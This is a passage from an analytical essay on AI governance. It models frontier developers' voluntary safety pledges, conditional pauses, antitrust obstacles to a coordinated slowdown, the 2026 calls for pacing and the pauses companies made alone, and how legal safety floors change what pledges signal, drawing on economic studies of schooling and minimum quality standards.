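| Punisher | Yes | Works safely if the other also commits, and punishes it for cheating |
| Non-punishing partner | Yes | Works safely if the other also commits, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Independent safe developer | No | Works safely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Works unsafely |

A punisher is a developer that slows down cheats, meaning developers that break their safety commitments, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. In one example, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's falls by 0.3. In another version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheats and the punisher strategy disappears. In both versions, developers that openly refused to commit go unpunished.

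Han and colleagues calculate which strategies spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, punishers in the lower part of the conflict range, and independent safe developers when the risk is high. Han and colleagues consider these outcomes best for the group. But when every unsafe developer faces punishment, whether or not it made a promise, punishment that is effective and places little burden on the punisher suppresses risk-taking even at low risk. If the burden is heavy, too much unsafe work survives in the conflict range. Institutional punishment gives similar results, although weaker penalties work less well there.

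Voluntary commitments work in the model because a punishing developer responds to any rival that refuses to commit by working unsafely itself, so the rival gains no head start by refusing.

The model is a poor guide to how much risk the public should accept, because in it a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as low. If the model included harm to bystanders, risk-taking would be desirable in fewer cases, and the freedom to refuse would look more dangerous.

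The analysis also assumes that partners notice cheating, and even then some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient. Han and colleagues expect the broad lessons to hold with more developers, but leave commitments among larger groups to future work. A real developer can't train the same model safely against a rival that has committed and unsafely against one that hasn't, so a single refusal could undo several agreements.

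### "We will pause if the others do"

The punisher's commitment is conditional, and Anthropic has described its own willingness to pause in similar terms, though more as a forecast than a pledge. In a 2026 essay on AI that designs its own successors, quoted by Felstead, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

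A developer gives up less by going first if its pledge is conditional, because it has no obligations until its rivals act. This also makes the pledge a weak signal. With full enforcement, an unconditional pledge of strictness 40 lowers a free-rider's expected payoff by 100. If the condition has a 10% chance of being met, the expected loss falls to 10, and the free-rider gains 90 overall as long as outsiders believe the pledge. A credible developer gains 96, so both sign and observers learn nothing from the pledge. Keeping free-riders out again would take a penalty of 5,000 and a pledge ten times as strict.

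If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. To avoid this, they would have to agree on when both will stop. Anthropic says a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

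Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first objection would disappear if everyone stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects the answer is no. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic would not pause indefinitely even if all the others did.

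A minimum-participation rule can solve the problem of who goes first. Developers sign a commitment, but none has to act on it until enough of them have signed. Environmental treaties use the same kind of rule. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer could take effect only once it was ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals.

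Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 90% chance of signing.

| Signatures required | Most rivals left unrestrained | Highest expected cost to a credible developer | Chance that enough sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 59% |
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 92% |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 99% |

(The costs assume that signatories keep the pledge once it takes effect.)

Requiring all five developers to sign before the pledge takes effect gives signatories the most protection, but it lets any one developer block the pledge. Requiring only four makes the pledge much more likely to take effect, but each developer is then tempted to stay out and leave the restraint to the other four. A high threshold can also give a late signatory bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto climate treaty in 2001, its supporters needed Russia's ratification to reach the required share of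 emissions, and Russia did not ratify it until 2004.

### Antitrust law

A binding agreement to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this group, and Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way.

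Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but developers have little assurance that rivals will stop. A formal agreement provides more assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, which would be easier to defend. But the features that make a pause dependable, such as verification and penalties for defecting, also help prove that competitors made an agreement. Han and colleagues propose using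 legal contracts to enforce safety promises, which could run into this problem.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that a court would view companies' promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research where each company still sets its own schedule. Joint research is legally safer, but it doesn't stop a careful developer from losing ground to rivals.

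### The calls for a slower race in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They made no promises about their companies' conduct. But John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge could make each company more confident that others would join an agreement.

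In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to only the first. The second is the step that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and he said some forms of it would need government support. According to Holland & Knight, companies could limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

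The leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Meta was not one of the four. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also agreed with the call to slow down. These replies cost little, and only Altman's, which matched the commitment on evaluators, included a specific promise about his company's conduct. Microsoft's Nadella backed work on mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

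The companies disagreed about whether antitrust law was an obstacle to cooperation. Amodei wanted government mediation or a waiver, while Altman said there was no need to wait for one. They may have meant different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and needed no waiver. But those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broad agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two senators proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would similarly cover information about threats.

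AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive and offered to meet any lab with a concern.

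Four subscribers to AI products have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says the plaintiffs accept that AI should slow for safety but object to private coordination. Their complaint cites Amodei's essay and the replies that day, and treats the July letter as an earlier step, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*. That letter is weaker evidence of a corporate agreement because it came from employees, not the companies. But the suit shows a risk of making conditional pledges in public, since a plaintiff can present one company's offer and another's approval as a deal.

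### Warnings that look like tactics

Amodei also had to persuade people that the danger was real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why a competitor's warning may fail to persuade. In its model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and they decide whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating a risk to slow down a rival.

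For example, suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. It expects its rival to report any real danger, but also to raise a false alarm half the time when there is none. A warning then raises the lab's estimate only to 33%. If the lab could check the evidence well enough to reduce false alarms to 5%, the same warning would raise it to 83%. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

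In the model, labs that fear falling behind their rivals may require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning fails to bring joint action. A lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse can also damage trust in everything the labs share. Warnings are most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

Some critics were suspicious of Amodei's appeal to slow AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chinese state media called the appeal a response to Chinese competition, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware reports. But some of Amodei's evidence came from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which outside researchers had investigated.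 Rivals could trust that evidence more easily than his claim that AI was now greatly speeding up its own development, which relied partly on the companies' own accounts.

On 30 November, Amodei published his proposals for legislation. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

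Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, concludes that the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay brought "no new laws, no real enforcement". In that time the companies had signed the voluntary White House accord and some had given evaluators access, but neither step required a rival to slow down.

### Pauses made alone

Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without a binding agreement. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this.

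OpenAI paused again in September. In their November statement, Altman and Brockman said that pausing had hurt the company's competitive position and that OpenAI had acted without knowing what standards its rivals followed.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a model. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. He said the company would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

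OpenAI's pauses show that competition doesn't make unilateral restraint impossible, but they were short, and the company had reasons to stop even if its rivals didn't. Suppose a developer would lose 160 by pausing while two rivals continue, but would expect to lose 120 from another incident if it didn't pause. Pausing would then leave it only 40 worse off, which a free-rider might accept too. The pauses are therefore better evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks than that it would keep a pledge requiring large sacrifices.

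Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of willingness because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. But the company could afford the delay better than most, having just raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, and it had not committed to delaying again. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

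A delay of a few weeks also doesn't show that a company could pause for much longer without falling behind its rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay could use up about half of its lead.

Anthropic also doubts that a longer pause by one company would help the public. It cited the risk from less careful rivals when it dropped its pause pledge, and it has argued that stopping alone would change which company leads without giving society a better way to decide what to do next. The 2026 pauses don't settle whether it is right. Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was about to hold back its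 own releases, but this doesn't show that Google moved faster because of Anthropic's restraint.

Competition could also explain why Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference may be innocent, since in the numerical model a credible developer can accept more restraint when its rivals are restrained too. But a free-rider could just as easily recommend the longer wait, because the recommendation would not burden it unless Congress made the wait law.

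## What a mandatory floor does to the signal

If Congress made developers wait 60 days before using a new model in research, outsiders could no longer learn anything about a company from its 60-day wait, because free-riders would have to wait too. A credible developer could still stand out by waiting longer, but only if being believed were worth the extra delay.

### Four kinds of floor

A law can act on different parts of the numerical model.

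| What the law does | Example | What changes in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets a minimum of conduct | Outside testers must have every covered model for 30 days | A free-rider's strictness rises from 0 to m |
| Makes developers publish a plan and follow it | A fine for breaking the company's own safety framework | The breach penalty, F, rises |
| Makes audits compulsory | An outside auditor inspects each developer every year | The probability of detection, d, rises |
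| Defines who may use a label | Only companies that pass an inspection may call a model "independently tested" | Weak members lose the shared name |

Only a minimum standard of conduct sets how careful a developer must be. Under a duty to follow a published plan, the developer still chooses what the plan contains, and an audit checks conduct against whatever standard already applies. Both kinds of law can still turn an empty promise into a reliable one. If a company caught breaking its word would lose 200 in reputation, a fine of 300 raises the total penalty to 500, which is enough to keep free-riders from signing a pledge of strictness 40. If the penalty is already 500, an audit that raises d from 0.1 to 0.4 also keeps them from signing.

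A law on who can use a label helps companies that share one. If three credible developers and two free-riders use the same label, barring the free-riders from using it raises its value to each remaining member from 60 to 100. But a company that doesn't want the label can carry on as before.

### Adding a minimum to the model

Suppose the law requires a strictness of m and regulators enforce it. The free-rider does exactly m. A credible developer that wants to stand out has to go far enough beyond m that the free-rider won't follow. Each extra unit costs the free-rider 5 and being believed is worth 100, so the distance must be at least 100/5 = 20. The credible developer, for which each unit costs 2, is willing to go up to 50 beyond the law. A pledge therefore separates the two when

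m + B/c_O ≤ s ≤ m + B/c_C,

or between m + 20 and m + 50. With a floor of 10, the free-rider moves from 0 to 10 and the credible developer from 20 to 30. Outsiders can still tell them apart, and both are more careful than before. The credible developer pays for this, because it now nets 40 instead of 60.

A mandatory floor needs enforcement, because a free-rider whose safety costs are 5 per unit would save 100 by ignoring a floor of 20 units. If regulators catch 40% of violations, the fine has to be at least 250 (100 ÷ 0.4) to make the free-rider comply.

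The signal also works only if developers can pledge far enough above the floor. Suppose the strictest feasible pledge is 50, perhaps because nobody knows how to build stronger safeguards. With a floor of 30, a credible developer can only barely separate itself by pledging 50. With a floor of 35, the free-rider could match that pledge for 15 × 5 = 75 and gain a reputation worth 100, so it would. The public might not mind, since even the least careful developer would now do more than the credible one did without a law. But outsiders would no longer know which companies to trust on matters the law doesn't cover.

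The model so far assumes that each unit of strictness costs the same, but the fiftieth day of testing may well cost more than the first, because by then customers are waiting and rivals are catching up. If strictness s instead costs c·s²/2, the free-rider gains nothing by following once 2.5(s² − m²) = 100, which gives s = √(m² + 40).

| Floor (m) | Pledge that separates | Distance above the floor |
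| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 |

(The different cost formula puts strictness on a different scale from the earlier examples.)

Going from the floor to the level that sets it apart always costs the credible developer 40, so it has as much reason to stand out as before. But a higher floor makes the difference harder for observers to detect. If they can measure strictness only to within about three points, they can tell 6.3 from 0 but not 8.7 from 6.

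A floor may also make being believed less valuable. Customers care which developers are credible because a free-rider might harm them, and they have less to fear once the law makes the worst developer safer. If B falls from 100 to 60, the credible developer needs to go only 12 beyond the floor. With a floor of 10, it would stop at 22, slightly above the 20 it would have chosen without a law. With a floor of 5, it would stop at 17, so the law would make the best developer less careful. In this model, the best developer's conduct improves only if each unit of floor lowers B by less than 5. Nobody has measured how much less customers or recruits would care about credibility after an AI safety law.

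Regulation can also change how outsiders should interpret other signals. Sengupta (2010) analyses firms that signal their environmental performance through their prices. Under weak regulation, a clean firm has higher costs than a dirty one, so a high price suggests that a firm is clean. Under much stronger regulation, the clean firm can have lower costs, and a low price may then be the better sign. Similarly, a quick release by an AI developer might suggest corner-cutting today, but after a strict testing law it might suggest that the developer already had good testing in place.

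An enforced floor, m, limits how little a free-rider can do while using the name of a shared pledge. Three credible developers abandoned the pledge of strictness 35 once two free-riders had joined. If the law requires 20 of everyone, the free-riders do 20 and fall short by only 15. Keeping the pledge then costs each credible developer 30 beyond the cost of obeying the law, so the three could tolerate seven free-riders if B stayed at 100. But if they raised the pledge to 55 to stay as far above the law as before, they could again tolerate only one. The floor doesn't make anyone keep the part of a pledge that exceeds m.

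### Compulsory schooling as a test

Governments have run a similar experiment by raising the school leaving age. If education only signals ability, as in Spence's example, making weaker pupils stay until 16 should lead abler pupils who used to leave at 16 to stay longer so that they still stand out. If school only teaches useful skills, the abler pupils have no reason to change their plans.

Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, tested this with American attendance laws. They found that the laws raised enrolment even in age groups not directly affected. This fits signalling (which they call sorting) and contradicts the theory that school only builds skills. However, states that passed attendance laws may also have been building schools or attracting employers who wanted educated workers, and either could have kept older pupils in class.

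Later evidence is less favourable to the signalling theory. IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?* illustrates the two predictions with England and Wales, where the school leaving age rose to 15 in 1947 and to 16 in 1973. In *Does Education Raise Productivity, or Just Reflect It?* (2004), Arnaud Chevalier, Colm Harmon and colleagues found little support for signalling in the British evidence. Raising the leaving age mainly kept in school those who would otherwise have left at the old minimum.

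Some US states have more recently set school-leaving ages above 16. According to *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?*, these laws produced small but significant increases in school completion and college attendance, although many had exceptions or were not properly enforced. The increase in college attendance could be the upward shift that Spence's theory predicts, but some students may have gone to college simply because the law kept them in school long enough to qualify.

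The evidence from wages is also inconclusive. Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Till von Wachter found that compulsory schooling did not raise wages in Germany, whereas most studies elsewhere found a return of 10% to 15%. They suspect that German pupils learn the most useful basic skills earlier, an explanation that has little to do with signalling.

Finland shows more clearly how people at the minimum behave. It extended compulsory education to age 18 in 2021, and *Compulsory Schooling in the 21st Century* (Junttila, 2025) associates the reform with a 20% fall in dropout between ages 15 and 18. Dropout then rose sharply for a time once the law no longer applied, so some students did only what the law required, like the free-rider in the model. But the law did more than delay dropout, because students in the first affected cohorts were 1.5 percentage points more likely to finish secondary school by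 age 20.

The evidence for an upward shift is therefore mixed, and the shift could be stronger or weaker among AI developers than among pupils. A few famous companies can watch and respond to each other's safeguards more easily than thousands of teenagers can respond to each other's choices, which could strengthen the shift. But the companies also have lawyers to tell them exactly what the minimum requires, which could weaken it by making it easier to do no more than that.

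### Minimum quality standards

Economists have long studied similar rules for products and professions, which they call minimum quality standards. The usual argument for them assumes that buyers can't judge quality. Suppose three sellers offer goods worth 20, 60 and 100, and each good costs three-quarters of its worth to supply. Buyers who can't tell the goods apart will pay the average worth, 60. The best seller needs 75, so it leaves. The average then drops to 40, and the middle seller leaves too because it needs 45. If the law bans goods worth less than 60, buyers will pay 80 for either of the remaining goods, and both sellers stay.

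Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), showed that this kind of deterioration occurs generally in markets where sellers know more than buyers. He found that minimum standards improve welfare in several cases, though usually without reaching the best possible outcome. They are more likely to help when better quality is cheap to provide. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high. A high standard can keep out competitors, so a start-up could have reason to worry about a safety rule that the leading AI companies wrote for themselves.

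Leland's results depend partly on his assumptions about suppliers' costs. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger made different assumptions and rejected Leland's conclusion that such markets generally supply too little quality. He did confirm that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable.

Healthcare Economist, summarising Leland's article, notes that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. With certification, buyers can see who meets a standard and remain free to buy from someone else. This is a good argument for a protected label if the buyer bears the risk, but it is weaker for AI, because a customer who knowingly chooses an uncertified model could use it to attack people who had no say in the choice.

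A floor can raise the quality of the best products even when buyers see quality perfectly and firms don't need to signal it. In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991), firms choose a quality and then compete on price. A floor pushes the low-quality firm closer to the high-quality one, which makes price competition stronger. The high-quality firm then improves its product to reduce that competition, even though it already met the standard. Ronnen finds that a well-chosen standard raises welfare, and considers the case for a standard stronger for safety products, which benefit people other than the buyer.

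*A dynamic perspective on minimum quality standards under Cournot competition* credits Ronnen with showing that a floor also narrows the gap between the two firms, as it does in the numerical model when extra strictness becomes more expensive. But the welfare gain depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) assumes that firms compete on quantity instead of price, and finds that a mild standard always lowers total welfare. AI developers do some of both, since they undercut one another's prices but can also run short of the computing power to serve customers.

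The argument for a floor is simpler when companies share a reputation. In the earlier example, five developers shared a pledge, and those that cared only about profit broke it. If a law makes all five keep it, each pays 40 for a reputation worth 100. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, study markets where buyers can never identify who produced a good, and find that minimum quality standards improve welfare.

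An industry might enforce such a standard without the government. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) shows that suppliers can have good reason to do this, but less so when monitoring is expensive or the group is large. There are few leading AI developers, which favours self-regulation, but monitoring them requires seeing inside companies that guard their secrets from one another.

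### Would developers retreat to the minimum?

A common objection to floors is that companies will treat the legal minimum as all that can be expected of them. A developer that now does 20 because it worries about its reputation might do 10 if the law required only 10. In the model, this happens if the floor lowers B so far that standing out is no longer worthwhile.

A small penalty can also lead people to treat an obligation as something they can pay to avoid. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When some centres started fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they had paid for the extra time. A developer might likewise treat a small fine as the price of skipping a safety test, even if its staff would once have thought skipping it was wrong.

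Evidence from pollution rules points the other way. In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) studied American pulp and paper mills. When regulators imposed fines, even on other mills, many mills that usually discharged less than the legal limit cut their discharges further. Credible enforcement therefore improved the conduct of plants that already did much better than the minimum standard, as well as those that fell short of it.

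One possible reason is that firms leave themselves a margin for error. Suppose the law requires a score of 50 for a developer's safeguards, and the inspector's measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that wants no more than a 5% chance of failing must aim for about 66. It would have much less reason to aim that high if inspections were rare or the fine were trivial. A paper mill's discharges are easier to measure than an AI developer's safeguards, so regulators might struggle to produce the same effect in AI.

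### When a weak rule lowers safety

Enforcement doesn't help if the law puts the duty on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer makes the model somewhat safe, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each added unit of safety costs more than the last.

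Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and stops, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, so the final product has a safety of 0.50.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, which is less than the product's current safety level. The rule makes the product less safe, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. Doing all the work would cost the specialist 0.49², or 0.2401, and it would receive 0.245, so it would still make a tiny profit and stay in business. The developer therefore stops investing in safety and keeps its half of the revenue, and the specialist stops at 0.49.

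The table compares these outcomes with a stronger law that requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1.

| | No rule | 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the final product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 | 0.2500 |
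| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.2500 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 may seem trivial, but with an even split any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect. At the bottom of that range the product loses a quarter of its safety. (Laufer and colleagues' own example lets the companies renegotiate the split after the rule, which gives the developer about 88% of the revenue. It then still adds some safety, but the final product again reaches only 0.49.)

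Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist will backfire unless one company takes all the revenue. The range of harmful requirements shrinks as the specialist's share grows. In another of their examples, with three specialists, a rule that applies only to specialists makes the product less safe in two of the three fields.

The effect disappears if the requirement is at least as high as the safety the companies would reach anyway. Suitable requirements for both companies also prevent it, because the developer can no longer leave all the work to the specialist. The risk is therefore greatest when a law regulates uses of AI but exempts the companies that build the underlying models.

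The model also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. A maker of hospital software can filter bad medical advice, but it can't protect the developer's model weights from thieves. A regulator can't sensibly assign that duty to the specialist, so it has to regulate the developer.

The last column of the table shows why companies might welcome a strong law. Both earn more when both invest more, but without a law each would cut its own investment after the other had committed. The law prevents this. Laufer and colleagues say companies would be willing to pay for such a commitment device, which could explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

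### A duty to keep one's word

A law that punishes developers for breaking their published plans can encourage them to publish vague ones. Outsiders seldom agree that a developer has broken a vague promise, so in the numerical model, raising the penalty from 500 to 1,000 raises a free-rider's expected loss only from 25 to 50. That is still less than the 100 it gains in reputation.

The higher penalty also makes precise commitments riskier for honest companies, because outsiders sometimes wrongly accuse them of a breach. A company's lawyers could reasonably suggest replacing "will" with "may".

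But the same law makes precise promises more believable. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and a credible developer clearly pledges a strictness of 40, with an even chance that the pledge is tested. The developer gains 100 by being believed. It expects to lose 40 by keeping the pledge and, at the earlier error rate of 5%, another 25 to false accusations, which leaves 35. A free-rider would gain nothing by copying the pledge. If customers and officials rewarded only clear plans, credible developers would have good reason to write them, and a vague plan would suggest that its author was a free-rider. This works only if people read the plans closely enough to tell clear ones from vague ones.

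Lawmakers can specify which risks a plan must cover, which tests it must name and who inside the company must approve a release, so they don't have to rely on careful readers. Developers would then have to meet a minimum standard as well as keep their promises. Lawmakers can also require developers to give notice before weakening their plans. Otherwise a company could avoid the penalty by rewriting a promise just before it would have broken it.

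### Voluntary action that keeps the law away

Companies may improve their conduct because they fear a law, and the improvement may prevent the law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this. Firms first decide how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which is costly. Firms can prevent the lobbying by cutting pollution enough that consumers no longer think it worth the effort.

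For example, suppose the public values each unit of strictness at 1 and could win a law requiring 40 units through a campaign that would cost it 15. If developers voluntarily adopt 26, a campaign would gain the public only another 14, less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. It ends up with 26 instead of 40 − 15 = 25, and the developers avoid the stricter law. Both sides are slightly better off, although AI is less safe than it would have been under the law.

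This works only when campaigning is neither too hard nor too easy. If campaigning cost the public 50, nobody would campaign and developers could safely do nothing. If it cost 2, developers would have to do more than 38 to prevent a campaign, so preventing one would save them almost nothing.

In the 1998 working version of the article, Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not restrict. Total releases in the United States still fell 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after adjusting for the chance that pollution had led people to join. This suggests that companies responded to the threat of regulation, though the federal government had also started making them publish their releases.

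They also show that under certain conditions both firms and consumers gain when voluntary action replaces lobbying, because consumers would otherwise choose to lobby. But they warn that the result may be further from what is best for society than the law would have been. Making it easier for consumers to campaign could backfire if firms stopped acting voluntarily and waited for the lobbying to begin.

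Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can't reverse their voluntary steps, which seriously weakens the comparison with AI. A factory that installs cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but Anthropic could drop its pause pledge by publishing a new policy. If developers promise 26 to prevent a law and fall back to 10 once lawmakers lose interest, the public would have done better by campaigning for the law. A pledge is a much better substitute for a law when the developer can't quietly withdraw it, or when lawmakers can revive the bill quickly.

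### Why a company might ask for regulation

Voluntary action can also make regulation more likely. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a firm's voluntary cuts in pollution may deter campaigns for stricter rules, or may encourage stricter rules that raise its rivals' costs. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when a firm would choose to encourage stricter rules.

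In his model, two firms can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. One firm has an advantage with the cleaner technology. The government wants to require it only if it is cheap enough, but doesn't know the cost. If the firm with the advantage adopts it early and the government concludes that it is affordable, the resulting law hurts the rival more.

The firm can't convince the government that the technology is cheap just by saying so. In one of Denicolò's examples, scaled so that the firm earns 100 per period without regulation, it would earn 156 under regulation if the technology were cheap and 127 if it were expensive. It would ask for the law either way, so the government learns nothing from the request. Adopting the technology early is more informative because, in this example, it costs the firm nothing if the technology is cheap but reduces its profit to 56 until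 the law arrives if the technology is expensive.

Even that signal can mislead. A firm with the expensive technology loses 44 at first but gains 27 per period afterwards, so it would consider bluffing if the time under regulation had more than about 1.65 times the weight of the time before it. Denicolò finds that the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good. He adds that the strategy requires rather restrictive conditions. For instance, the government must be unwilling to regulate without the signal, and the firm must gain more from its rival's difficulties than it loses through its own higher costs.

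He gives two cases that may fit. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its new standards on it, while the industry's trade association strongly opposed the rules. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the mid-1980s DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained considerable market power when the limits came.

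An AI company's support for regulation could have any of these motives. In the numerical model, a floor of 20 reduces a free-rider's payoff by 100 and a credible developer's by 40. Supporting a floor is a less costly signal than these losses suggest, because a single public statement rarely decides whether a law passes. If a statement raised the chance by one percentage point, it would reduce the free-rider's payoff by an average of 1, far less than the 100 its reputation would be worth.

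Outsiders learn more from a company's support for a rule when the company already does what it recommends. Anthropic's planned trial of a 14-day wait could show lawmakers how much a short delay slows research, but not the effect of the much longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Outsiders can also ask which companies a rule would burden most. A compulsory wait would probably slow Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, whereas expensive paperwork could hurt a start-up far more than a company worth $2 trillion.

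A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. DuPont made money from the limits on chlorofluorocarbons, but the ozone layer still needed protecting. Lawmakers therefore have to judge a proposed floor by what it requires and whom it protects, as well as by who is asking for it.

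## The legal minimums in force and proposed

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. California's law had been in force for almost a year, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union already regulated general-purpose models on its market.

| Type of floor | Law | What it requires | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
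| Minimum conduct | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers must test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
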